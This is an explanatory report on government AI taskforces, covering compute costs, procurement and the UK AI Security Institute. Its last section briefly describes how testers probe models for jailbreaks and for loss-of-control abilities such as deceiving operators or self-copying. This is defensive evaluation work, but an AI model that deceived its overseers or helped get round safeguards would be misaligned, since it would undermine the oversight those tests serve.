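# State-funded foundation model taskforces: public computing, procurement and the setting of AI safety standards

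## What a government taskforce for foundation models is meant to do

A foundation model taskforce is a small government unit that works on general-purpose artificial intelligence, with its own budget, outside experts and direct access to a minister or head of government. The name comes from Britain. In April 2023, the UK government press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt...* announced money for AI infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, and gave the unit the task of "acting as a global standard bearer for AI safety". Other states have since pursued some of these aims through public laboratories, national contests and purchasing rules.

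### Foundation models, compute and open weights

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on a very large and varied dataset so that they or others can adapt it to many tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. The same model can summarise a taxpayer's letter, translate it and write code for the database that stores it. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models available at a given time.

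Training a model and running it are separate costs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Running the finished model, or inference, costs money for every question, and more with newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A ministry that never trains a model therefore still has to own or rent computing power for as long as its staff use one.

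That computing power is usually called compute. The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, and training effort is measured in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip working for one hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments on large language models (foundation models for text), collects the published figures. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days per chip. It reported a cost of $5.576 million, or $2 per GPU-hour.

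That price covers only the final run. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Lu and colleagues, estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final run, because teams try out many configurations first. Bengio and colleagues also count data and specialised labour, and put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Figures of "six million" and "hundreds of millions" may therefore both be correct, because they cover different parts of the work.

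An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source. A ministry that has downloaded a copy keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the model. For the same reason, nobody can recall a dangerous model after release, and users can strip out its safeguards. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

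### Buying a product and paying for research

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building works by public bodies under public rules. In Britain, the main rules are in the Procurement Act 2023. According to UK government guidance, the Act generally applies to contracts above a set value unless they are exempt. Large laptop orders and large chatbot subscriptions are both ordinary cases.

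In research and development procurement, a government pays a firm to develop and test something not yet on the market. The European Commission's *Pre-Commercial Procurement* describes one version, in which a public body hires several rival suppliers to work on the same problem in parallel. They design a solution, build a prototype and then test a small batch of first products, and the buyer drops some suppliers after each phase. Suppliers keep the intellectual property, while the buyer gets rights to use and license it. The buyer may take some of the first products, but these must make up less than half of the contract's value, and a large order needs a separate purchase. The European Commission's *Types of innovation procurement support* reserves this method for problems with no solution close to the market. If a product is nearly ready, or already on sale in small quantities, the public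 body should buy it instead.

The choice affects how far a government can favour its own firms. isurv's *What is regulated procurement?* says the British act leaves most research and development contracts outside its scope. The European Commission says its version falls outside international procurement agreements, so a buyer may require suppliers to do most of the work in the EU or associated countries. In return, the public body accepts a larger risk of ending up with nothing that works. The boundary between research and finished products is blurred for foundation models. A general chatbot is a finished product, but one that reliably answers questions about Welsh planning law in Welsh may still be a research project.

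### A ladder of control

Sovereign capability is a state's ability to obtain, run, adapt or train AI without another party's permission. It comes in degrees. Lu and colleagues identify two ways to buy a model and two ways to build one, with hybrids in between. The options that give a state more control also cost more.

| Route | Control | Money | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through a provider's interface (API) | Provider sets price, version and rules, and can suspend service; data leaves government networks | Payment by use, almost nothing up front | Staff to connect and check the service |
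| Private deployment of a provider's model | Version stays stable; data can stay inside approved systems; provider still owns the model | Licence or dedicated capacity; good value only at high volume | Staff to configure and secure it |
| Adapted open-weight model | Government holds and can change the weights, but had no say in the original training | Chips for further training and for running the model | Engineers who can prepare data, fine-tune and test |
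| Model trained from scratch | Government chooses data, design and built-in values | Often millions of GPU-hours, plus trial runs, energy and staff | A full team with experience of large training runs, which is scarce |

Singapore has tried both training models from scratch and adapting existing ones. AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, began its SEA-LION series by training two small models from scratch, because it wanted to learn how and because the licence of Meta's first LLaMA model ruled out commercial use. When open models with looser licences appeared, the team switched to training those models further on Southeast Asian languages. According to Lu and colleagues, this took about 76,000 GPU-hours for the version with 70 billion weights, whereas Meta had needed about 6.4 million to train a Llama 3 model of that size. The team later moved to a model with 27 billion weights because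 users in the region found the larger one too expensive to run.

So adaptation can take around an eightieth of the computing, but papers disagree about what it leaves out. *Project Greenhouse: Progress Toward Fully Open and Sovereign Agentic Search* (2026) argues that an institution that adapts a model inherits choices it cannot inspect, since developers of open-weight models need not disclose their training data or methods. Its example is a Chinese model that may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a method for continually retraining such models, argues that open-weight models, once years behind the leading closed ones, now trail them by only months, so sovereignty has come to depend more on technical skill than on capital. It adds that each new generation can start from the institution's own previous version, so dependence on the original model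 matters less over time.

That reply is persuasive about money but less so about inspecting training data, because further training can correct a known falsehood without revealing what else the original data contained. It also depends on developers continuing to publish good new open-weight models. If they stopped, a state could keep improving its last copy, but it would probably fall behind.

Training a model from scratch removes the problem of unknown data but creates others. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, more than half of them from faults in the chips or their memory. Lu and colleagues add that teams can buy the hardware, but cannot buy off-the-shelf software that trains the very largest models efficiently. Some of them led SEA-LION or Apertus, the Swiss public model that took about 6 million GPU-hours to train, so they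 know this first-hand, though they may also be inclined to favour building. Training from scratch does not bring independence in hardware either. Singh and Sengupta (2025) note in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

Governments can also combine routes. A state may reasonably rent a model for drafting letters but insist on holding the weights of one that handles police files. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, uses a bought model to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter but keeps the records in a private database, from which the model retrieves relevant information. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a partnership with the European firms Mistral AI and SAP to run AI for public administration in European data centres.

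How much sovereignty a government should seek is partly a budgeting problem, and Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, model it as one. They split sovereignty into data, compute, models and norms (local languages and values). Spending x on any of these yields a capacity of 1 − e^(−ax), which rises towards 1 with diminishing returns, where a measures how well the country turns money into results. Control over models also depends on an extra term, θ × D × C, where D and C are the capacities in data and compute and θ is the strength of the link between them. If either capacity is close to zero, so is the whole term, which means a supercomputer without usable data adds little control over models. With a fixed budget, a government does best by dividing its spending so that the last pound spent on each of the four brings the same gain.

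Openness to foreign models, cloud services and partners, O, runs from 0 to 1. It brings benefits of g ln(1 + kO), which tail off, and a risk of pO, which rises in a straight line. If α is the weight a government puts on sovereignty and λ its aversion to risk, the best level, where it lies between the two extremes, is

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

A government that is more worried about the risk opens less, but under the formula, complete isolation is best only when the benefits of openness are small compared with the risk. The assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dependence is doubtful. If a supplier withdraws, a state that gets half its AI from abroad can fall back on the other half, but a state that gets all of it from abroad has no fallback, so the risk should grow faster than the dependence. Singh and Sengupta allow for this faster growth but keep the straight line for simplicity.

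### Lock-in and industrial policy

Lock-in is a buyer's dependence on a supplier because switching has become difficult or expensive. It builds up through ordinary work, as when a department connects its case files to one provider's interface and staff write and test instructions for that provider's model. When the introductory price ends, the department must either pay more or redo that work for another provider. There may also be few other providers to switch to. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held 88% of the business market for access to language models through an interface.

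A state that builds its own model is still dependent, but now on chip suppliers and on a few engineers whom private firms would like to hire. The departure of one lead architect can set a project back by months or years. The model also becomes outdated as commercial providers replace theirs within months to about a year, and civil servants will stop using the official system if they find it worse than the one on their phones.

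Industrial policy is government action that steers investment towards chosen sectors or firms. A state that pays for a national model is usually practising industrial policy, even if it has other aims too. Lu and colleagues give the case in favour: domestic training creates research jobs and intellectual property, and it gives a government more bargaining power with foreign suppliers even if its model never reaches the frontier. On the other hand, a bought model immediately gives local firms a better base for their own products, and a country whose economy depends on farming or mining may do well to remain a user.

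Falling training costs favour waiting, but teams learn to train models by training them, so a state that waits accumulates what Lu and colleagues call "capability debt". They propose modest early spending on small training pilots and on tests in the country's own languages. This is a good argument for a competent team and a moderate amount of compute, but not for a national frontier model.

### Standards and legal requirements

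People use the word "standard" for things that are binding to very different degrees. A formal standard is a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use. A4 is a standard paper size, for example, but a stationer may sell other sizes. The International Trade Administration, a US agency, describes compliance with standards as voluntary in its account of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

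A contractual standard is a requirement that a buyer writes into its contracts with suppliers. One example is Cyber Essentials, a British certificate of basic computer security, on which the UK government has a procurement policy note. A firm without the certificate can still trade but cannot win the public contracts that demand it. A de facto standard is one that people follow because others do, as typists do with the QWERTY keyboard, without a committee or contract behind it. A legal requirement, such as the duty to wear a seat belt, applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they have agreed to it.

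One kind of standard can become another. Legislators can cite a formal standard in a statute, a buyer can copy it into a contract, and a standards body can adopt existing industry practice. This matters for a taskforce because it normally has no power to make law. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the body that took over the British taskforce's safety work. It states that the institute is not a regulator and that its evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, are not pass-or-fail. Such a body can publish a good test and hope that developers adopt it, bring a draft to a standards committee, or persuade the departments that buy AI to demand compliance.

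### Three jobs and the questions they raise

A taskforce may have up to three jobs: funding infrastructure, buying AI for public services, and setting safety standards. Combining them can help because the same publicly owned chips can train and test models, and a large buyer can require its suppliers to meet an otherwise voluntary standard.

There are also reasons to separate funding models from testing them. Officials who have put public money into a domestic model have a motive to test it leniently. They may also need foreign companies to hand over unreleased models for testing while they subsidise those companies' rivals. The UK government separated the work within the year, in November 2023, when it gave testing and safety research to the new institute and left the science ministry responsible for public-sector uses of AI and for strengthening national capability.

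Why should a state pay for foundation models when it can rent better ones than it is likely to build? Can a government taskforce set safety standards that others follow if it has no legal power over the companies? And what harm could result if industrial policy backs the wrong firms, or if public services rely on a few model providers?

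## The UK Foundation Model Taskforce and the vaccine programme it copied

British ministers have twice set up an AI taskforce modelled on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, in April 2023 and July 2026. Both times they cited the vaccine programme as evidence that a small unit with direct access to the Prime Minister gets results. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the taskforces' jobs are, and the Vaccine Taskforce had the unusual job of buying large quantities of products that did not yet exist.

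### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

The Vaccine Taskforce began work in April 2020 inside the business department. It had to find vaccines, buy them and secure the factories to make them. A new vaccine typically takes at least ten years to develop, and the department wanted one within 12 to 18 months. *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how officials chose between vaccines. They started with about 190 candidates and dropped every one that could not enter clinical trials that year, which left around 50. They cut these to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver what it promised. They examined 12 of these closely and opened negotiations with six companies. By mid-November 2020 the UK had outline agreements for seven vaccines.

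The UK government wanted so many vaccine candidates because the Taskforce put the chance that any one would prove safe and effective at between 5% and 10%, according to *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. If each of n candidates independently has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For seven candidates, that gives 30% at the lower odds and 52% at the higher. Assuming independence is optimistic, because two vaccines that use the same technology may fail for the same reason, so the Taskforce spread its orders over four types of vaccine.

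All seven eventually won British approval. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the probability of all seven succeeding would be about one in ten million, so the Taskforce had been far too pessimistic, at least about candidates that had passed its screening. The UK therefore had more vaccine than it needed and changed most of its orders.

| Vaccine | First order (million doses) | UK approval | What became of the order |
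|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 100 | December 2020 | About half used in the UK, half donated |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 40 | December 2020 | Raised in steps to 189 million |
| Moderna | 17 | January 2021 | Raised to 77 million |
| Janssen | 30 | May 2021 | Cut to 20 million, all donated |
| Novavax | 60 | February 2022 | Cut to between 1 and 16 million |
| Valneva | 60 | April 2022 | Cancelled in September 2021 |
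| Sanofi-GSK | 60 | December 2022 | Cut to 7.5 million |

Vaccines from Janssen, Novavax, Valneva and Sanofi-GSK made up 57% of the doses first ordered but contributed almost nothing to the British campaign. Over-ordering on this scale made sense in 2020, when the department estimated that its work could bring benefits of between £11 billion and £231 billion.

The contracts left much of the risk with the taxpayer. By 8 December 2020, the day vaccinations began, the government had signed five contracts worth £2.9 billion for 267 million doses. According to the National Audit Office, it had agreed to pay £914 million of this up front, before the regulator had approved any vaccine. If a vaccine failed to win approval, the government could recover all of the up-front money under one contract, part of it under two, and none under the other two. In four of the five, it also agreed to cover the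 companies against claims over side effects, without an upper limit. The five contracts averaged almost twice the £294 million per vaccine budgeted in the original business case.

In return, companies could start production before their trials ended, and early customers got early deliveries. The UK Vaccine Taskforce said in its account of 2020 that early deals also gave the health service time to prepare. The taskforce had prioritised Pfizer-BioNTech over Moderna because Moderna would probably deliver up to four months later.

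The Taskforce also spent more than £405 million on manufacturing, where short-term measures were more useful than new buildings. It paid for extra bioreactors at Oxford Biomedica's existing factory, which made the active ingredient for over 76 million doses, and for a plant in Wales that filled vials. The government put £141 million into a new Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire, which its board decided to sell in April 2022. It put another £127 million into a site in Braintree that the COVID programme turned out not to need.

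Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, chaired the Taskforce until December 2020 and reported directly to the Prime Minister. By late 2020, about 80 of its roughly 200 staff had come from outside the civil service. Bingham set the strategy but did not control the money. A civil servant answered for the Taskforce's performance, and a panel of four ministers approved every vaccine contract. Officials still had to write a full business case for each investment, but the process was faster. The Treasury raised the amount the department could commit to a single investment from £70 million to £150 million, and the department cut its review of larger proposals from four weeks to between seven and nine days.

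The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites health officials' estimate that vaccination may have averted as many as 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021. By then the programme had £8.3 billion in funding up to March 2022, of which £4.6 billion was for the Taskforce. But the Taskforce does not deserve all the credit. The health service gave the injections under a separate programme. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* praises the Taskforce but also credits the country's existing science and clinical research, and the medicines regulator's new approach to authorisation. The government had been funding Oxford's vaccine technology since 2016, and drug companies had potential customers all over the world.

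### What ministers promised in April 2023

The plan for foundation models borrowed two parts of the vaccine programme. Its spending on infrastructure roughly corresponded to the vaccine factories, and its procurement for public services to the advance purchases of vaccines. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published by the UK government on 24 April 2023, presented the procurement as a way to "create opportunities for domestic innovation". Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months, by late October.

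The taskforce was also to help direct about £900 million that the government had already set aside for computing. The money was for an exascale supercomputer (one capable of at least a billion billion calculations a second) and the AI Research Resource, a pool of AI computing power for researchers.

Without that computing money, the new taskforce had a budget of £100 million. The Vaccine Taskforce's first full business case was for £5.2 billion, 52 times as much. The Vaccine Taskforce expected to spend £91 million on staff and overheads alone, almost as much as the new taskforce's entire budget.

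It was also less clear what the money should buy. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities, broad adoption across the economy, better public services, world leadership in foundation models and leadership in AI safety. A hospital that needs help with discharge letters next spring should probably rent an existing model. Renting would not create a British developer able to compete with OpenAI, and £100 million would have covered only a small part of the cost of doing so.

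None of the government's three main statements about the taskforce during the rest of 2023 mentions the pilots promised in April or shows how it divided the £100 million. The last, published on 2 November, just after the six months had run out, refers to NHS trials of AI for detecting breast cancer but does not connect them with the taskforce. The pilots may still have run, since the science department kept the public-sector work and was to report the taskforce's spending in its own accounts.

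By November the UK government was also describing the money differently, citing the same £100 million in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* as evidence that it was spending more on AI safety than any other country.

### From public services to frontier safety

The taskforce's purpose began to change in June, when the UK government named Ian Hogarth as chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The taskforce would concentrate over the following months on safety research, ahead of a global AI safety summit that Britain was to host in the autumn. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

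Hogarth started with few specialists. In June, only one of the science department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April. On 7 September, 11 weeks after Hogarth arrived, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report under that new name. Its researchers now had more than 50 years of frontier experience between them. Combined years of experience are an odd measure of a state's capability, but the list of people was impressive. Yarin Gal of Oxford was to join as research director, and other recruits had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

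Hogarth described the mission as building a team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. His report does not mention buying AI for public services. The closest it comes is the appointment of Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, to the advisory board to advise on how AI was affecting front-line work.

The new direction suited the taskforce's £100 million budget better than the old one, because that sum could not have bought Britain a place at the frontier but could pay for a strong team of testers. The team had something to test because the companies had promised access, and it had a deadline because of the summit. But in changing direction the taskforce gave up advance purchasing, the Vaccine Taskforce's main method.

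The Foundation Model Taskforce also had no unusual freedom to spend. In June ministers had promised it the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority", but according to the September report it followed the same rules as the rest of government, with ordinary Treasury controls and the department's top civil servant responsible for the accounts. The Vaccine Taskforce had also worked through civil servants and ministers, but it had higher spending limits and a ministerial panel ready to approve its contracts.

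In November, at the summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth, the research team and the advisory board moved to the institute, along with the job of testing frontier models. The work on public services and national capability stayed in the department "as policy functions", as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023), and so became ordinary departmental work without an outside chair or a direct line to the Prime Minister. About six months after the announcement, the part of the taskforce that most resembled the vaccine programme had therefore lost the structure that ministers had copied from that programme. The government conditionally promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade.

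### Five arguments for public money

Ministers have given several reasons for spending public money on foundation models at all, and each supports a different kind of spending.

The case for a subsidy depends on benefits that developers cannot charge for, because investors tend to underfund work that mostly benefits other people. Safety research is a good example, since a laboratory that publishes a better test for dangerous capabilities helps its competitors and the public for free. In April 2023 ministers pointed to research suggesting that foundation models could triple the growth rate of national productivity. That forecast alone does not justify a subsidy, because developers can charge firms for tools that save them money.

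AI companies do pay for safety research, partly because an accident would drive customers away. In its November 2023 paper, the UK government accepted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, but said that outsiders could not verify the results and that there was no common standard of quality. This objection seems right, because a company cannot independently check itself, however much it spends. It is a good argument for public funding of tests, shared data and neglected research, but a weak one for funding a general-purpose national chatbot, except perhaps in languages with too few speakers to interest a commercial developer.

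The need for secrecy is a narrower argument for government testing. To find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester needs to know where real attempts usually go wrong, and publishing that information would help the next attempt. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that only governments can run national security tests, because these need very sensitive knowledge and could have legal consequences for private organisations.

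"Only" is too strong, because governments routinely clear private contractors for secret work, and the taskforce itself brought in Trail of Bits, a security company, and people from RAND, a research organisation. But officials still need their own specialists to decide what a contractor may see and how worried to be about the results. This is probably the safest of the arguments, but the need it identifies would be cheap to meet, since the government would only have to fund a testing team with secure computers and would not have to buy any British models.

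A state also needs expertise to regulate AI and to buy it. Donelan argued that governments would make effective policy only if they understood the technology better. Three years later, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), drew a parallel with the industrial revolution in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which started with four inspectors.

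A sceptic could accept all this and still prefer that the government pay for outside advice when it needs it, since engineers it trains may leave for better-paid jobs in industry. Hogarth's answer was that good researchers come for the work. He wanted to offer them the resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including computing power and deep access to the companies' models. A buyer who knows nothing about a subject also cannot tell good advice from bad, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that sell them. Hiring them as civil servants reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it, so rules such as the one that made Hogarth sell his shares are important. The argument therefore supports permanent staff and enough compute for their research, which is much less than a national model would need.

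The promise to use procurement to help British firms rests on a different idea, that early orders are valuable to a young company. A public contract brings revenue, a demanding user and a reference to show the next customer. But a department that buys for this reason is trying both to get a good service and to build up an industry, and these aims can conflict because the best product may be foreign. The Vaccine Taskforce gives this argument less support than its place in the announcement suggests. It bought from companies in several countries, and foreign companies supplied two of the three vaccines that the British campaign mostly used. The UK government's review lists over £500 million of later private investment in vaccine manufacturing, but does not show how much of this the companies would have made anyway.

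Supporters can reply that a department can use the staged research contracts the European Commission describes instead of committing itself to one domestic firm. These contracts keep the loss small if none of the products works. The approach depends on officials being willing to drop a British supplier for a better foreign one, which is hard when ministers have announced the scheme as support for British industry.

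Finally, a state may pay for assured supply. In 2020 and 2021 there was not enough vaccine, and the countries that had signed contracts early got their doses first. Models do not run out in the same way, because a provider can give a second government access without taking it away from the first. Governments would therefore seem not to have to wait their turn.

Buyers do have to wait for the chips, buildings and electricity that a model needs, however, and a supplier can cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to scarcity. Some backup is therefore sensible. The vaccine programme suggests starting with backup that can be ready quickly, since bioreactors in an existing factory supplied the campaign, while the two new sites, which cost a combined £268 million, did not. For AI, that would mean reserving capacity in existing data centres and keeping a tested fallback model before paying for a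 new one. Backup can be worth buying even if it is never used, but spending on it should be proportionate to the risk.

### How far the vaccine analogy holds

In 2020 almost everyone agreed on what a vaccine was for, and a clinical trial could show whether it worked. The medicines regulator then decided whether to approve it. The Vaccine Taskforce could make its contracts depend on that decision, and for one vaccine it secured a full refund if the vaccine was not approved.

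There was no such decision for a foundation model in 2023, and the AI Safety Institute did not offer to make one. "Better public services" is too broad a goal to serve as a standard, because a tax office may care most about accuracy, a hospital about confidentiality and a job centre about whether people can understand the answer. A department can still set a test for a particular job. For instance, it might pay a supplier only if the supplier's system answers 98% of a sample of tax questions correctly. That would be a sensible contract, but the department would have to devise and defend the test itself, with no national regulator to settle disputes.

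Models also date so quickly that a government takes a large risk if it commits to one for several years. Spreading the money over seven models would not help much if an eighth soon overtook them all. With vaccines, one early success was enough to start the campaign, and the government could order more of whatever worked. A government buying AI in advance would do better to reserve computing capacity, or the right to switch to a newer model, than to commit to a named product.

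The difference in lifespan is easy to exaggerate, since the virus kept changing too. The Vaccine Taskforce bought more vaccine for booster campaigns, and the health service later gave people updated versions. The Taskforce closed as an emergency organisation in September 2022, but the UK Health Security Agency took over its supply work as a permanent function. Similarly, the AI taskforce became an institute in November 2023, and ministers meant the institute to last.

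The vaccine taskforce also had more bargaining power. Vaccine companies wanted large orders and somewhere to run trials, and the UK could offer both, including a national register of over 540,000 trial volunteers. Frontier AI companies had private investors and customers around the world, and £100 million shared among several projects would hardly have changed their plans. The government could offer them knowledge of security threats and a summit where they could be seen cooperating. That was enough to obtain a promise of access to models, but it gave the government little leverage over companies that later changed their minds.

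The vaccine programme's organisational methods are the easiest part to transfer because they do not depend on the product being a vaccine. The programme recruited outsiders, approved contracts in days, dealt with several suppliers and got a decision from the Prime Minister when departments disagreed. The evidence that these methods caused its success is limited because it comes from a single emergency, in which money was unusually easy to obtain and companies were already racing to finish.

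### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce of July 2026

Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, revived the model on 24 July 2026, when the government announced an AI Taskforce. The announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, again cited the vaccine programme, this time as proof that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could achieve extraordinary results. The Taskforce is to direct and carry out the government's whole AI strategy, spread the use of AI through the public sector and help the economy grow.

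The new unit's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister. He was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and later its science minister. In April 2020 the business secretary asked him to give the Vaccine Taskforce scientific leadership, and Bingham became its chair the following month. The announcement simplifies this history by crediting Vallance with leading that taskforce. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the new unit and attends Cabinet. *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (Civil Service World, August 2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, who had been director of the 2023 taskforce, would run the unit as director general.

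The new unit has experienced people, but fewer outsiders at the top than its predecessors. Ministers brought in Bingham and Hogarth, who were investors, while Vallance and Ilott had already worked in government. Having insiders in charge may help more than it hurts, since the work is now largely persuading departments to change how they operate. Responsibility is rather scattered. The chair answers to the Prime Minister, while the Taskforce answers to both Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. The Vaccine Taskforce had a similar problem, as its chair was not accountable to either of the departments involved, and officials did not settle the exact duties of the civil servant in charge until November 2020.

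The comparison is weakest on remit. The Vaccine Taskforce bought vaccines, and the health service gave them to people. Spreading AI through the public sector is much more like giving the injections than buying the vaccines. Even as a buyer, the Vaccine Taskforce suffered because it was distant from the people who would use what it bought. In the summer of 2020, Public Health England complained that some of the taskforce's senior groups lacked people with experience of vaccination, and neither that agency nor NHS England had regular senior seats on the programme board until September.

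The 2026 reorganisation could recreate that distance. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, moved AI strategy and public-sector adoption to the centre of government, and sent the Government Digital Service, which builds and improves online public services, to the culture department. Dunlop, of the Institute for Government think tank, called this a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. The digital service includes the government's own AI incubator, so the AI minister no longer has the specialists who build AI tools in either of his departments. She adds that the service struggled to bring about digital change when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being near the Prime Minister does not guarantee influence over departments. The arrangement could still work, because a taskforce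 can borrow staff and insist on joint plans, but it will have to spend some of its time rebuilding links that existed in July.

The reform also brings testing and adoption back together. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute, which was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, moved to the centre of government along with the Taskforce. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, would be the institute's Vice-Chair and the Taskforce's security adviser (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Departments could benefit from having the institute's findings before they sign contracts. But a government eager to show that it is using AI may not welcome test results that slow it down, and the officials who promote the technology now sit close to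 those who look for its faults.

The ministers' announcement of July 2026 gives neither a budget nor a date for the first pilots, though ministers gave both in April 2023. Parliament will have to ask for them before it can judge whether the new Taskforce is working.

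## The AI Security Institute: setting standards by testing models

In September 2023 Britain's AI taskforce claimed that its evaluations would help set a standard for the world. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has since tested unreleased models from leading American companies, given away its testing software and run joint tests with other governments. Nobody is obliged to follow AISI's methods, so a fair test of the claim is whether others choose to use them, whether developers change their products because of its results, and whether it can go on testing when a company or a foreign government stops cooperating.

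### Powers, money and staff

The AI Security Institute's website describes it as a directorate of the science department, though ministers moved responsibility for it to the centre of government in July 2026. The institute has no legal power over developers. It cannot compel a company to share a model, and ministers would need new legislation to change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

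The UK government also said in the institute's founding paper that AISI would not aim to call any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. A company can therefore release a model immediately after receiving a bad test result.

Labour promised something stronger before it won the 2024 election. Its manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, committed the party to "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie was still asking for this when Burnham was Prime Minister or likely to become so. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, said the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

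Narayan also said AISI had more than a hundred technical experts. Its funding was about £66 million a year, according to its website in 2025. Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, as cited by Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

Because a tester without powers cannot fine a company, the company risks less by showing it a fault and may hand over material that its lawyers would fight to keep from a regulator. But the company decides what to hand over and when, and it can stop.

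### How AISI tests a model

Companies can refuse AISI's requests to test their models. If a company agrees, the testers usually need more than the product its customers will see. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said that for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse it gave AISI, among other things, prototypes of the safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. Testers can use these versions to find out what a model is able to do, then test the protected model to see how much of that an ordinary user could get from it.

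The testers then choose which risks to examine. The founding paper listed four areas: help for criminals and weapon-makers, harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. Each is too broad to measure directly, so testers must turn it into narrower questions. For example, "Could this model help with a cyberattack?" might become "Can it break into this practice network, with these tools, in this many attempts?"

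Hacking is comparatively easy to test. Testers hide text inside a practice computer system, and the model passes if it breaks in and reads the text. Letting a model help make a pathogen would be unsafe, so biological tests use substitutes such as difficult laboratory questions, and specialists have to judge how much a good answer would help a real attacker. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that AISI worked on such dual-use science with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body. Testers also need to keep some tasks secret, because published ones may be in a model's training data.

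A low score may mean that a model cannot do a task, or that the testers did not get its best performance. They try to rule out the second explanation by giving the model better instructions, more time, software tools and repeated attempts. Repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of at least one success, which is also why the Vaccine Taskforce ordered several vaccines. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and the 64% matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

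Testers attack a model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers something it should refuse. According to the founding paper, the methods range from automated or manual attacks on the whole system to close study of single components.

Failing to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance (0.97^100) that every attempt fails. Across a million malicious requests, a 3% rate would mean about 30,000 successes. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which random attempts do not capture. The institute's founding paper accepted that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's abilities or show that its safeguards worked.

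Finally, AISI reports its findings to officials and to the company, which can fix faults before release. It also publishes some results, but publishing a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous. Outsiders must therefore take some of the evidence on trust, which is awkward because AISI hopes others will copy its methods.

### Inspect, the testing software

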